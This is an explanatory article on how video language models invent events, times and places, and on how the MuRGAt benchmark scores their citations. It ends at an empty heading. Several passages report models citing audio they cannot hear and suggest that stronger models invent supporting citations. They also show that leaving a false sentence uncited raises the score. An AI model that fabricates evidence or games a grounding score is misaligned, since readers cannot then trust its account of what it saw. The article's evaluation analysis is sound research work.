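# Invented times and places in language-model descriptions of video, and how grounding is measured

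## How language models turn video into text, and what makes a description grounded

A video language model takes video as input, usually as a selection of still frames and sometimes with the sound, and answers in text. Such models write captions, answer questions about recordings and summarise long footage for people who have not watched it. Their descriptions tend to read smoothly, but some contain events, times or places that the footage does not support, and a reader who has only the text cannot identify these errors. They occur partly because the model receives so little of the video.

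### From footage to words

A three-minute clip at 24 frames per second contains 4,320 still pictures, or frames. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each frame must also be converted into tokens. Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models lists 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise. At the higher figure, the clip would take about 1.1 million tokens, more than a model with a one-million-token limit can accept, so software selects a sample of the frames. Gemini's default is one frame per second, which reduces the clip to 180 frames and 46,440 tokens, plus 32 tokens per second for the sound.

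The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a vision encoder, a neural network that turns each frame into a grid of numerical features. A much smaller network then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, in the same format as the language model's text tokens. The language model receives a single sequence of visual tokens, time markers and the words of the user's request.

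From that row it produces the description one token at a time. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *SEASON*, write the video as a set of frames V, the request as Q and the answer as tokens y₁ to y_N. The probability of a whole answer is then a product of one term per token:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid V,Q)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid V,Q,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

In practice, V contains only the frames sampled from the video, and each new token depends on the earlier text as well as on those frames. Once a description contains "the woman picks up the kettle", the continuation "and pours the tea" becomes likely, even if no frame shows tea.

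### What falls between the frames

Suppose the software spreads n frames evenly over the three minutes, so the gap between frames is 180/n seconds. If an event lasts d seconds and begins at a random moment, the probability that at least one frame falls within it is d divided by the gap, or 1 if d is longer than the gap. A realistic value of d is 0.54 seconds, the median length that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found when they timed 609 brief events in *Moment-Video*, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about such events.

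| Frames from a 3-minute video | Gap | Chance of catching a 0.54 s event | A 2 s event | A 5 s event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.5 s | 2% | 9% | 22% |
| 64 | 2.8 s | 19% | 71% | 100% |
| 180 | 1 s | 54% | 100% | 100% |

Checking a description against one frame is also a weak test, because a picture of a cup in mid-air does not show whether the cup fell or somebody threw it.

Even spacing works less well when a video has cuts, because shots (the stretches between cuts) differ greatly in length. If one static shot fills half of the clip, it gets four of the eight frames, all nearly identical, while a three-second shot has a 13% chance of getting any. For this reason, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, built a sampler that divides the frames among shots. They also state that the model cannot recover a critical frame once the sampler misses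 it.

Published frame rates can mislead because most set-ups cap the total number of frames. Liu and colleagues ran several models at a nominal eight frames per second with a cap of 128 frames. A three-minute video reaches that cap and is sampled at one frame every 1.4 seconds. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), a paper on compressing long videos, uses two frames per second with a cap of 768 frames, which a video reaches at 6 minutes and 24 seconds.

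Missing frames cause some of the errors, but far from all of them. Liu and colleagues had people inspect the frames that each model received for 300 questions. At one frame per second, 42 to 44% of the necessary events were properly visible, depending on the model's settings. At eight frames per second, 90 to 97% were. But even on the questions where the reviewers judged the eight-per-second frames sufficient, four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered only 21 to 32% correctly. People who watched the videos scored 84% on a sample of the benchmark.

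Part of the remaining difficulty is finding the right frame among many. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a study of how models count simple events, denser regular sampling helped a Gemini model only when there were few events to count. Supplying three frames centred on each event raised exactly correct answers on a bouncing-ball task from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. This method requires already knowing where every event is in the video, so the result is an upper bound, not a practical remedy. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a newer mode in which the model requests particular segments and raises the frame rate where it needs more detail, and reports accuracy gains of up to 7%. Gemini still samples at a fixed one frame per second by default.

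### Markers of time

In the 64-frame version of the clip, the 37th frame comes from roughly 1:40, but the model can only work that out if its input indicates how far apart the frames are. A description can therefore give the wrong time for an event that is plainly visible in a frame.

Developers have tried several ways of marking when each frame occurs. Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, encoded time in the position number attached to each visual token. The Qwen team found that long videos made these numbers very large and sparse, and that training needed examples at many different frame rates. Qwen3-VL instead places a written time, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames, which makes the input somewhat longer. Gemini adds a timestamp every second. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in time, compares placing written times among the frames with listing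 all the frame times at the start of the prompt.

These markers matter because most models tested in *Know-Show* (2025), including Qwen2.5-VL, reached less than half of human performance at placing events in absolute time. *Know-Show* also addressed the problem by writing timestamps between the frames, which required no retraining. However, timestamps can't locate events more precisely than the frame sampling allows. If frames are sampled every 2.8 seconds, a claim that something happened at exactly 1:12 is more precise than the frames can support.

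### Grounding, and four ways to lose it

A statement about a video is grounded if what a viewer can see or hear in the video supports it. A hallucination is a statement that the video does not support. An omission is something that happens in the video but is missing from the description. Narrative fluency is how well a description reads as one connected story. A reader can judge fluency without watching the video, so a high fluency score is not evidence of grounding.

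People often use "hallucination" for several different failures. In the three-minute kitchen clip, for example, a red cup might fall off the table at 1:12 while a woman stands at the stove. "The woman washes the cup" is an invented event if she never washes it. "The cup falls at 2:05" reports a real event at the wrong time. "The cup falls from the shelf" gets the place wrong, as would a description that put the table on the wrong side of the room or moved the scene to a restaurant.

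The remaining error can occur in a sentence that is true. Some systems attach citations that point from a sentence to its evidence. Suppose "a red cup falls off the table" carries the citation (visual, 0:20–0:25). If the cup falls at another point in the video but stands undisturbed throughout those five seconds, the sentence is correct and the citation is wrong. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MuRGAt, a test of such citations, and found that strong models often cite the wrong material even when their answer is right. A wrong time in a citation can look like a wrong time stated in the sentence itself, but only the second will mislead a reader who ignores citations.

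Terms vary between papers. Wu and colleagues use "spatial hallucination" for any object or attribute absent from the frames, so the term covers many invented things as well as misplaced ones.

### Why thin evidence can still yield a plausible sentence

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to January 2026, divides video hallucinations into two groups. In dynamic distortion, the relevant things are visible, but the description misrepresents how they relate over time by getting their order, duration or number wrong, or by confusing one person or scene with another. In content fabrication, the description makes a claim that has no clear visual evidence and comes from associations the model learned in training or from a sound that overrides the picture.

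The survey's test case is the sentence "The person is standing up". If the video shows somebody sitting down, the description has reversed the event, which is distortion. If nobody changes posture, the description has invented an event, which is fabrication. Putting events in the wrong order is also distortion. A left-right mistake fits neither group well, since the survey concentrates on errors specific to video, and a true sentence with a wrong citation falls outside the scheme.

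The survey attributes distortion to weak encoding of time, and fabrication to weak visual grounding, which lets learned expectations take over. In one example of fabrication, a model reports that a watermelon breaks when shot, though it stays whole in the video. In another, the video shows a kitchen and the model adds somebody cooking. Each description is likely to be true of similar videos, and next-token generation tends to produce likely descriptions. One suspected expectation of this kind is the narrative prior, a tendency to favour a coherent storyline over what the footage shows.

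Liu and colleagues provide a rough measure of how well a model can answer without the evidence. They removed the frames that showed the decisive events and asked 300 questions again. Accuracy fell from 30.7% to 15.7% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 25.3% to 14.7% for Gemma-4-31B. The frames mattered, but both models still gave more than half as many correct answers without them, presumably because the surrounding scene and the wording of the question allowed a fair guess. The questions had short answers, so the figures do not transfer directly to free description. They do show that a correct statement is weak evidence that the model used the right part of the video.

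The survey classifies errors by comparing the description with the video, but the model received only a sample of the video's frames. An event labeled "distorted" may have fallen between two of those frames, in which case the model filled a gap rather than distorting something it had received. The label describes the error in the text and does not identify its cause.

### Checking a description fact by fact

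Suppose a model writes "At 1:12 a red cup falls off the table and the woman laughs", but the woman does not laugh. A single verdict on the whole sentence would be too crude. *FActScore* (2023), a method by Min and colleagues for checking written text, therefore splits long answers into atomic facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, defines these as short statements containing a single piece of information. The example sentence contains four: a cup falls off the table, the cup is red, it falls at 1:12, and the woman laughs.

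The checker then decides whether the evidence entails each fact, meaning that the fact must be true given what the evidence shows. The footage around 1:12 entails the first three. It does not entail the laugh, and still would not if the woman had her back to a camera that recorded no sound. A statement can be true in the world and still fail, because the checker tests only whether the given source supports it.

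Precision is the share of the description's facts that have support. Recall is the share of the facts that matter in the video that the description contains. Their harmonic mean, F1, is high only when both are high:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{facts in the description}},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{\text{important facts mentioned}}{\text{important facts in the video}}$$

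$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{Precision}\cdot\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}$$

The example has a precision of 3/4. If an annotator lists six important facts in the clip and the description contains three of them, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 0.6. If the description were only "A cup falls off the table", precision would rise to 1, recall would drop to 1/6, and F1 would fall to 0.29. FActScore measures only precision, and the paper that introduced it warns that a model can raise its score by producing fewer facts. This problem affects any comparison between a model that writes short descriptions and one that writes long ones.

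Precision and recall can also refer to different quantities. In MuRGAt, precision measures whether each cited segment is needed, and recall measures whether the cited segments together support the fact. A description could score well on both and still leave out most of the video.

Atomic checking can miss errors in how facts are combined, which matters particularly for stories. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that gets a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it. But some of the facts are about an American football figure of that name and others are about a swimmer, so the paragraph as a whole describes no real person. A video description can likewise merge two women from different shots into one, and smoother prose makes the error harder to spot.

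### The claim under examination

In a brief qualitative comment on their results, Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models often hallucinate spatial or temporal details to keep a narrative fluent, while models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash stay more faithful with minimal, shot-by-shot descriptions. The comment leaves open whether favouring a coherent story causes the invented details, and whether larger models produce more of them. It also implies a remedy, plain shot-by-shot description, which might avoid the errors or might just make fewer statements that could be wrong. Answering these questions depends on which errors and omissions the existing metrics can detect.

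## The MuRGAt test: scoring citations by coverage and attribution F1

Wan and colleagues released MuRGAt (Multimodal Reasoning with Grounded Attribution) in February 2026 and presented it later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their remark about larger models and fluent narratives came from this test, which has models answer multiple-choice questions rather than describe a video. The model must reason in prose and cite the part of the video that supports each thing it reports.

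The questions come from two existing collections. *WorldSense* (2025) contains 1,662 clips with sound, averaging 141 seconds, and 3,173 questions that require both picture and sound. *Video-MMMU* (2025) contains 300 expert-level teaching videos and 900 questions, some of which require applying the lesson to a new problem. Answers to Video-MMMU questions therefore tend to contain more deduction and less plain observation.

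A citation names a modality and a time, such as (visual, 0:15) or (audio, 0:42–0:46), but not a region of the picture. The instructions require a citation at the end of every sentence that contains a factual claim and forbid numeric times in the sentence itself. A model may write "towards the end", but it must put "1:12" in the parentheses. A model that wrongly places the cup's fall at 2:05 can give that time only in its citation, so MuRGAt provides almost no information on how often models state wrong times in running text.

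### Three steps from a response to a verdict

Gemini models do the checking. Gemini 3 Pro decides whether each sentence is checkable, meaning that it describes something specific that a viewer could see or hear, such as "A red cup falls off the table." Sentences that mix observation with reasoning also count as checkable. The model excludes general knowledge, opinions and conclusions such as "Therefore option B is correct." Checkable sentences without a citation count in the coverage figure but are not checked further.

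Gemini 3 Flash then turns the cited sentences into atomic facts. It first replaces pronouns with the people or things they refer to, using only what the response has already mentioned. If a response introduces "a man" and later calls him a doctor, the earlier sentence keeps "a man". It splits even short descriptions, so "the music is lyrical and flowing" becomes two facts, one that the music is lyrical and one that it is flowing. Each fact gets all of its sentence's citations, unless a citation appears mid-sentence beside a particular claim. The responses that people annotated averaged 25.6 facts each.

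Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives one fact at a time, with only the cited segments of the video. For recall, it checks whether the segments together entail the fact, and for precision, it checks which of them are needed to do so. A model that cites an irrelevant segment alongside a good one loses precision but not recall.

Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about how a physics video defines repulsive forces as positive on a graph. The sentence cites four seconds of audio and one moment of the picture. It splits into two facts, that repulsive forces are positive and that the video defines a convention. Together the cited segments support both facts, so recall is 1. The first fact needs both segments, but the second needs only the audio. Three of the four fact-citation pairs are therefore necessary, and precision is 0.75.

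The paper's definition of precision is slightly inconsistent. One passage bases it on whether a fact strictly needs a citation, and another on whether the citation supports the fact. These criteria give different results when a model cites two segments that each show the whole event, because both segments support the fact but neither is strictly needed. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, one of the text-based methods that MuRGAt builds on. They marked a citation as irrelevant only if it could not support the statement by itself and the remaining citations could support the statement without it.

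### The formulas and a worked example

Citation coverage is a proportion of sentences, while precision and recall apply to the facts in the sentences that have citations. A fact–citation pair is one fact and one of the citations attached to it.

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\text{checkable sentences with at least one citation}}{\text{all checkable sentences}}$$

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\text{necessary fact–citation pairs}}{\text{all fact–citation pairs}},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{\text{facts that their citations fully support}}{\text{all facts in cited sentences}}$$

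Attribution F1 is the harmonic mean of this precision and recall, and the combined score multiplies it by coverage:

$$\text{MuRGAt score}=\text{Coverage}\times \text{Attribution }F_1$$

Suppose a model answers a question about the kitchen clip in six sentences. Gemini 3 Pro removes the last one, "Therefore option B is correct". Four of the remaining five have citations, so coverage is 4/5, or 0.80. Those four sentences split into ten facts. Eight facts have one citation each and two have two, which makes 12 fact-citation pairs. The cited segments support six of the ten facts, including the two with two citations. Each of those two needs only one of its citations, so six pairs are necessary.

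Precision is 6/12 = 0.50 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 = 0.545, and the score is 0.80 × 0.545 = 0.436.

Now suppose the four unsupported facts all came from one sentence, and the model had left that sentence uncited. Coverage drops to 3/5. Six facts and eight pairs remain, so recall rises to 1, precision to 0.75 and F1 to 0.857. The score rises from 0.436 to 0.514, although the response makes the same unsupported claims as before. Wan and colleagues multiply by coverage to penalise models that cite a few facts and leave the rest ungrounded, but here the rise in F1 outweighs the drop in coverage.

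Two older tests of written answers count an uncited statement as a failure. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined citation recall as the share of all checkable statements that citations fully support, and Gao and colleagues also gave uncited statements zero recall. Under either rule, dropping a citation cannot raise recall. MuRGAt never checks an uncited sentence against the video, so its score is the same whether that sentence is true or invented.

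A further complication arises in published tables, which report averages over many responses. Suppose one response has coverage 1.0 and F1 0.8, and another has 0.2 for both. Average coverage is 0.6 and average F1 is 0.5, so their product is 0.30. But the individual scores are 0.80 and 0.04, which average 0.42. In general:

$$\overline{\text{Coverage}\times F_1}=\overline{\text{Coverage}}\times\overline{F_1}+\operatorname{cov}(\text{Coverage},F_1)$$

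The covariance term is positive when responses with higher coverage also tend to have higher attribution F1. For Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, an Alibaba model that takes both sound and video, average coverage on WorldSense was 47.6% and average F1 was 53.3%. Their product is 25.4%, but the reported score is 29.0%.

### How well the automatic score matches human judgment

To validate the method, Wan and colleagues had people annotate four models' responses to 20 questions, ten from each collection, for a total of 80 responses and 600 sentences. The annotators agreed 73.7% of the time on whether a fact was checkable. The researchers kept every fact that at least one annotator had marked as checkable, which retained 216 facts that a stricter rule would have discarded. The annotators agreed 86.1% of the time on whether the cited segments supported a fact. Neither figure corrects for chance. Two annotators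 who each randomly labelled 80% of facts as checkable would agree 68% of the time.

The researchers then compared the automatic scores with the human ones using Pearson correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.97 for coverage, 0.65 for precision, 0.59 for recall and 0.86 for the combined score. Simpler methods matched the combined human score less closely. Asking Gemini 3 Pro for a single rating from 1 to 5 gave a correlation of 0.35, and asking it to rate each sentence separately gave 0.58.

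The figure of 0.86 is good evidence that the automatic score ranks responses well, but much weaker evidence that it detects invented details. Scoring coverage mostly requires noticing whether a sentence has a citation. Invented details would show up in recall, which requires watching the footage and deciding whether it shows what the sentence claims. Automatic recall has a correlation of 0.59 with human recall, so it accounts for about a third of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35). The sample is also small, with 80 responses covering only 20 different questions, and the reported 95% confidence interval for the combined score's rank correlation is 0.74 to 0.91.

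The researchers themselves reviewed 50 random judgments about whether a segment supported a fact, and agreed with 47. The other three involved unclear boundaries, such as speech running across two cited segments. With only 50 items, 94% agreement is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 98%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 as a judge was noticeably lower, at 72.9%, when measured against the annotators' 917 labels. F1 and agreement are not directly comparable, but the result from the larger set deserves more weight.

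Gemini judges might also favour Gemini responses, so the researchers tried changing the models that select sentences and split them into facts. The correlation with human scores rose slightly, to 0.88, when Gemini 3 Pro did every step, and fell to 0.76 when GPT-5.2 did the two text-only steps. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sign of favouring its own responses, which it scored at 40.0, against 44.7 for those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard pipeline ranked the models in the same order as the annotators.

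This is decent evidence against simple favouritism. But a Gemini model judged the footage in every configuration, because GPT-5.2 does not take video and sound directly and the Qwen models were much weaker judges. If related models misread the same frame in the same way, the judge will accept the writing model's mistake, and these substitutions would not reveal it.

The "Attribution" column contains recall in the paper's main table of human scores but F1 in the tables of automatic scores, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. In the full version of the human table, each model has the same precision on both question collections, so those precision figures presumably pool the two.

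### Results across models

Wan and colleagues next ran eight models on 100 new questions from each collection. The table shows scores for the five models that accept sound, when they wrote citations as part of their answers. All values are percentages, with WorldSense before the slash and Video-MMMU after it.

| Model | Coverage | F1 | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9 / 88.2 | 66.5 / 64.5 | 64.4 / 56.9 | 66.2 / 86.0 |
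| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 / 63.4 | 64.9 / 67.3 | 51.7 / 41.8 | 70.0 / 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 / 63.0 | 65.4 / 63.4 | 54.1 / 41.5 | 66.5 / 84.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 47.6 / 34.6 | 53.3 / 21.8 | 29.0 / 9.8 | 54.0 / 40.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 52.7 / 36.3 | 56.3 / 7.6 | 31.3 / 4.8 | 61.0 / 51.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, had a recall of about 70%, so the segments it cited did not support about 30% of the facts in its cited sentences. Adding citations after the answer, or building the answer with a search program, changed these scores and had mixed effects on accuracy.

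Differences in the combined score often come from coverage alone. On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same number of questions correctly, but Pro's combined score was 15 points lower because it left more than a third of its checkable sentences uncited. Its attribution F1 was slightly higher than Flash's, 67.3% against 64.5%. These component scores don't support Wan and colleagues' interpretation of the gap as a sign that stronger models answer from what they learned in training and then invent supporting citations. Pro's uncited sentences may well have come from learned knowledge, but that can't be determined from the score.

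The same caution applies to the experiments with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On WorldSense, more effort raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 45.6% to 51.7%. Almost all of this gain came from coverage, which rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, while F1 changed by less than a point. For Gemini 3 Flash, going from minimal to high effort lowered the score from 69.7% to 64.4% and F1 from 70.5% to 66.5%.

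Formatting errors can also look like poor grounding. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking answered half of the Video-MMMU questions correctly, but its F1 was 7.6%. Wan and colleagues report that it struggled to write timestamps in a valid format, so an unknown part of the low score is due to formatting rather than to what the model perceived.

Requiring citations had no consistent effect on accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on WorldSense fell from 71.4% to 70.0%, which Wan and colleagues describe as a tax on reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 62.3% to 66.5%. With 100 questions, chance can easily produce differences of this size.

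### Right answers with the wrong evidence

MuRGAt reports both accuracy and citation quality, but its tables do not show how many correct answers came with bad evidence. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted these in *EvaOmni*, using much newer models. They asked 24 models 1,027 questions and required each answer to include the intervals of sound and picture that supported it. They compared these intervals with ones that experts had marked in advance, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the time that both sets of intervals share divided by the total time that either covers.

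Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most accurate model, with 79.4% of answers correct. It answered 41.8% of the questions correctly with an IoU of at least 0.5 for both sound and picture. It answered another 38.2% correctly but had an IoU below 0.5 for sound, picture or both, so nearly half of its correct answers came with poorly located evidence. When the researchers multiplied correctness by the lower of the two IoU values, Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 35.1%, and human experts averaged 94.3%. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer-generation model, reached only 19.1%.

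IoU is harsher than MuRGAt's check. If an expert marks ten seconds and the model cites four of them, IoU is 0.4, even if those four seconds show everything the answer depends on. Hu and colleagues also used a lenient measure that gives credit for any overlap with a marked segment, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 70.8% on it. The model's shortfall on IoU therefore probably comes more from intervals that are too long, too short or slightly displaced than from citing an entirely different part of the video.

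Finding the right interval is difficult even without a question to answer. *RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models could locate moments from indirect requests, such as a request for the action that caused a later fall. The target segments averaged 9.5 seconds in videos averaging 108 seconds. The best model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, reached a mean IoU of 49.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 44.4%. A model can therefore notice an event but cite the wrong interval because it is poor at locating events in time.

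Models show a similar gap with location. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering*, gave models four outlined objects and asked which one supported the answer. Most open-weight models performed close to chance, and answering the questions well was not associated with choosing evidence well. The models in that study date from 2025. MuRGAt has no equivalent task, and can detect a misplaced object only if the response states its location.

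### Citing sound without hearing it

Three of the eight models in MuRGAt cited audio even though they have no audio input: Qwen3-VL-Instruct, Qwen3-VL-Thinking and Molmo2. On Video-MMMU, 185 of the 586 citations from Qwen3-VL-Thinking (31.6%) were to audio. On WorldSense, the judge accepted 58.5% of Qwen3-VL-Instruct's 58 audio citations as relevant.

A model that sees somebody speaking can guess roughly what they are talking about, and the soundtrack at that moment may confirm the guess, even though the model did not get the fact from the soundtrack. A citation that passes the test shows that the evidence exists at that point in the video. It doesn't show that the model used that evidence, and these three models certainly did not.

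Models that do process sound also had more trouble with it than with pictures. On Video-MMMU, 71.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's visual citations passed, against 45.7% of its audio citations. Part of this gap may come from the judge. Hu and colleagues, who used intervals marked by people, found that six of the seven models they analysed located sound slightly better than pictures.

### Errors and omissions outside the score

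Citation coverage divides only by the number of checkable sentences the model wrote, so multiplying by it does not penalise omissions. A description consisting of one correctly cited sentence can score 1.0 no matter what else happens in the clip. Measuring content coverage, the share of a video's important events that a description mentions, requires a separate list of those events, which some later tests supply.

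Gao and colleagues found this problem with written sources. A system that copied the first two sentences of the top search result, and cited that result, got almost perfect citation scores. It scored low on a separate measure of correctness because the copied sentences left out most of the answer. MuRGAt also reports answer accuracy separately, but a correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence that a description is complete.

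MuRGAt's formulas don't depend on the length of a cited segment, so a model could also score well by citing the entire clip for every visual fact. If the judge handled the long segment properly, every true visual fact would pass with a precision of 1. EvaOmni's IoU-based measure would heavily penalise the same citation. MuRGAt gives each atomic fact equal weight, so easy facts can outnumber a wrong claim. For example, one sentence about a man with long hair in a pink shirt and a black vest yields several easy facts from a single frame, while a false account of what he did may count as only one.

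The score does not measure fluency either. Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge the fluency, usefulness and citations of answers from four search engines. The engines whose answers seemed more useful had less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96, though across only four engines. The researchers suspected that some engines cited accurately because they copied closely from web pages, even when the copied text did not help the user. Wan and colleagues did not collect ratings of fluency or usefulness, so their scores cannot show whether responses that read better are also less grounded.

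The test does not show why a fact failed. Suppose a response cites 0:20–0:25 for the cup that falls at 1:12, and 1:12–1:14 for a laugh that never happens. Both facts fail and lower recall by the same amount, even though the cup did fall and the laugh is invented. A citation that ends half a second too early can have the same effect. To tell these cases apart, someone has to search the rest of the video for the event or read the failed facts one by one.

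## Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Flash: does the larger model invent more?

Wan and colleagues explain their remark about larger models in an appendix to the MuRGAt paper. They argue that Gemini 3 Pro tends to describe several shots as one coherent scene. This requires inferring where people are in relation to each other and how events connect, which the cited frames may not show. Gemini 2.5 Flash describes and cites one shot at a time, so it has fewer chances to make mistakes.

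This mechanism is plausible because often no frame shows the link between two shots, so a model that writes such links makes claims that are hard to support with any single citation. A model that writes better prose may also write more convincing links. If this explanation is right, Gemini 3 Pro should have a larger share of unsupported facts, and its failures should occur mostly in sentences that join shots. The same difference should appear between two models that differ only in size. Wan and colleagues report the shares of unsupported facts and give two examples of failures, but they did not test such a pair.

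### The two examples

In one example, a man with dreadlocks introduces a song. Gemini 2.5 Flash quotes him as saying "This is called, song to you" and cites the audio from 0:06 to 0:07. Gemini 3 Pro quotes the same words, punctuated as a song title, but cites only 0:06. The utterance lasts about 1.5 seconds, so Pro's citation covers only the beginning and the fact fails. Pro invented nothing here, and anyone who starts the video at 0:06 will hear the whole sentence.

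*Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) suggests that small timing errors of this kind do little damage. In its experiments, three video systems answered 2,522 questions about long videos, and the researchers controlled which stretch of video each system saw. Showing the correct stretch instead of a random one of the same length raised accuracy by 17 to 18 points. Making the correct stretch up to eight times longer caused essentially no loss of accuracy, and removing three quarters of the frames within it had only a small effect. These results indicate that finding the right part of the video matters much more than finding its exact boundaries, although the experiments tested machines answering questions, not people checking citations.

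The other example supports the argument better. Gemini 2.5 Flash describes a man in a white T-shirt speaking into a microphone and cites 0:06. Gemini 3 Pro describes two men sitting at a table with microphones. Flash's whole response scores 0.47, while Pro's scores less than 0.1.

Pro's sentence describes a layout, which a close-up of one speaker can't confirm. Whether Pro invented it depends on the rest of the video. If a wide shot elsewhere shows both men at the table, the sentence is true and only the citation is wrong. If the video never shows them together, Pro may have inferred the shared table from separate close-ups, which would be the spatial hallucination Wan and colleagues have in mind. MuRGAt would reject the fact in either case. Pro's low score doesn't show whether it invented the layout either, because a response with few citations scores poorly however accurate it is.

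### The difference in unsupported facts

The most relevant figure is recall, the share of facts that their citations fully support. The table shows recall and attribution F1, in percent, for both models when they write citations as part of the answer.

| Questions and judge | Recall, 2.5 Flash | Recall, 3 Pro | F1, 2.5 Flash | F1, 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from WorldSense, people | 65.8 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 59.6 |
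| 10 from Video-MMMU, people | 32.5 | 24.8 | 42.1 | 34.7 |
| 100 from WorldSense, automatic | 67.0 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| 100 from Video-MMMU, automatic | 68.5 | 71.3 | 63.4 | 67.3 |

In the human-scored sample, the smaller model scores higher on both collections, but chance could easily produce gaps of this size. If the facts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference in recall would be about 10 points for WorldSense and 6 for Video-MMMU. However, the facts come from only ten answers per model and collection, and an answer that misses one fact is more likely to miss others. A correlation of 0.1 between facts in the same answer would widen the Video-MMMU margin to about 14 points, well above the observed gap of 7.7.

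On the 100 further questions from each collection, the WorldSense gap almost disappears and the Video-MMMU gap reverses. If the larger model generally invented more, both gaps should have persisted in the larger sample.

The larger sample was scored by an automatic judge, which may be more lenient than people on this material. On Video-MMMU, the judge found support for 71.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's facts, while people found support for 24.8%. People judged different questions, and their ten may be an unusual selection, but Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a similar gap. The reversal is therefore evidence against the claim but does not refute it.

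### What "minimal" can mean

Wan and colleagues call Gemini 2.5 Flash's style minimalist, but it wrote far more than Gemini 3 Pro. These are the totals for the 20 responses from each model that people annotated:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 225 | 127 |
| Atomic facts | 719 | 445 |
| Facts per sentence | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Facts per response | 36 | 22 |
| Sentences with more than one citation | 58 (26%) | 21 (17%) |

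Flash put about 9% fewer facts into each sentence than Pro but made 62% more factual statements overall. Judging from recall on WorldSense, ten answers from Flash would contain roughly 81 unsupported facts, compared with roughly 56 for Pro. Flash's answers would therefore include more unsupported statements, even though these make up a smaller share of the text.

Flash also used many citations. Extra citations can raise recall by supplying missing support, so part of Flash's lead in the human sample may come from citing more rather than from more careful observation. The same pattern appears in the larger WorldSense run, where the judge checked 4,779 fact–citation pairs for Flash and 2,123 for Pro.

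"Minimal" must therefore mean that each sentence describes only what one shot shows. That reasonably describes the sentence about the man in the white T-shirt, but Wan and colleagues did not count how often either model wrote this way. A direct test would sort each model's sentences into those about a single shot and those that combine several, then compare how often each kind fails. The explanation would be supported if Pro wrote more sentences that combine shots and if these failed more often in both models.

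### Size or generation?

Google has not disclosed either model's parameter count, so "larger" is an inference from the product names. The two models also belong to different generations, and may differ in training data and in how they process video and handle timestamps. On Google's developer forum, KichangKim reported in *It seems Gemini 3 has lost its audio data interpretation capabilities* that Gemini 3 gave nonsensical times when asked to subtitle a song, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accurate ones. One user's report is weak evidence, but it describes a possible change between generations that is unrelated to storytelling. The "Song To You" example is the same type of error.

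The results for Gemini 3 Flash make a comparison within one generation possible. (Their appendix mistakenly introduces the case study as a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, although the examples come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.) The most useful figures here are for citation precision, split into pictures and sound:

| Model | WorldSense, visual | WorldSense, audio | Video-MMMU, visual | Video-MMMU, audio |
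|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8 | 52.0 | 77.7 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6 | 58.4 | 71.4 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.4 | 58.2 | 72.8 | 41.5 |

The visual columns contain the best numerical support for the claim that the larger model invents more. Invented layouts should show up as failed visual citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's visual citations passed more often than Gemini 3 Pro's on both collections, by 4.4 and 4.9 points. But Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro. If Flash is the smaller model of its generation, as its name suggests, size does not explain the drop. It coincides with the move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, and both Gemini 3 models are also better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at citing sound.

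Attribution F1 gives no consistent ranking within the newer generation: Gemini 3 Flash leads on WorldSense and Gemini 3 Pro on Video-MMMU.

The claim is also about fluency, which MuRGAt doesn't measure, so even a clear gap in grounding would not show that a tendency to write smooth narrative caused it.

### More reasoning before the answer

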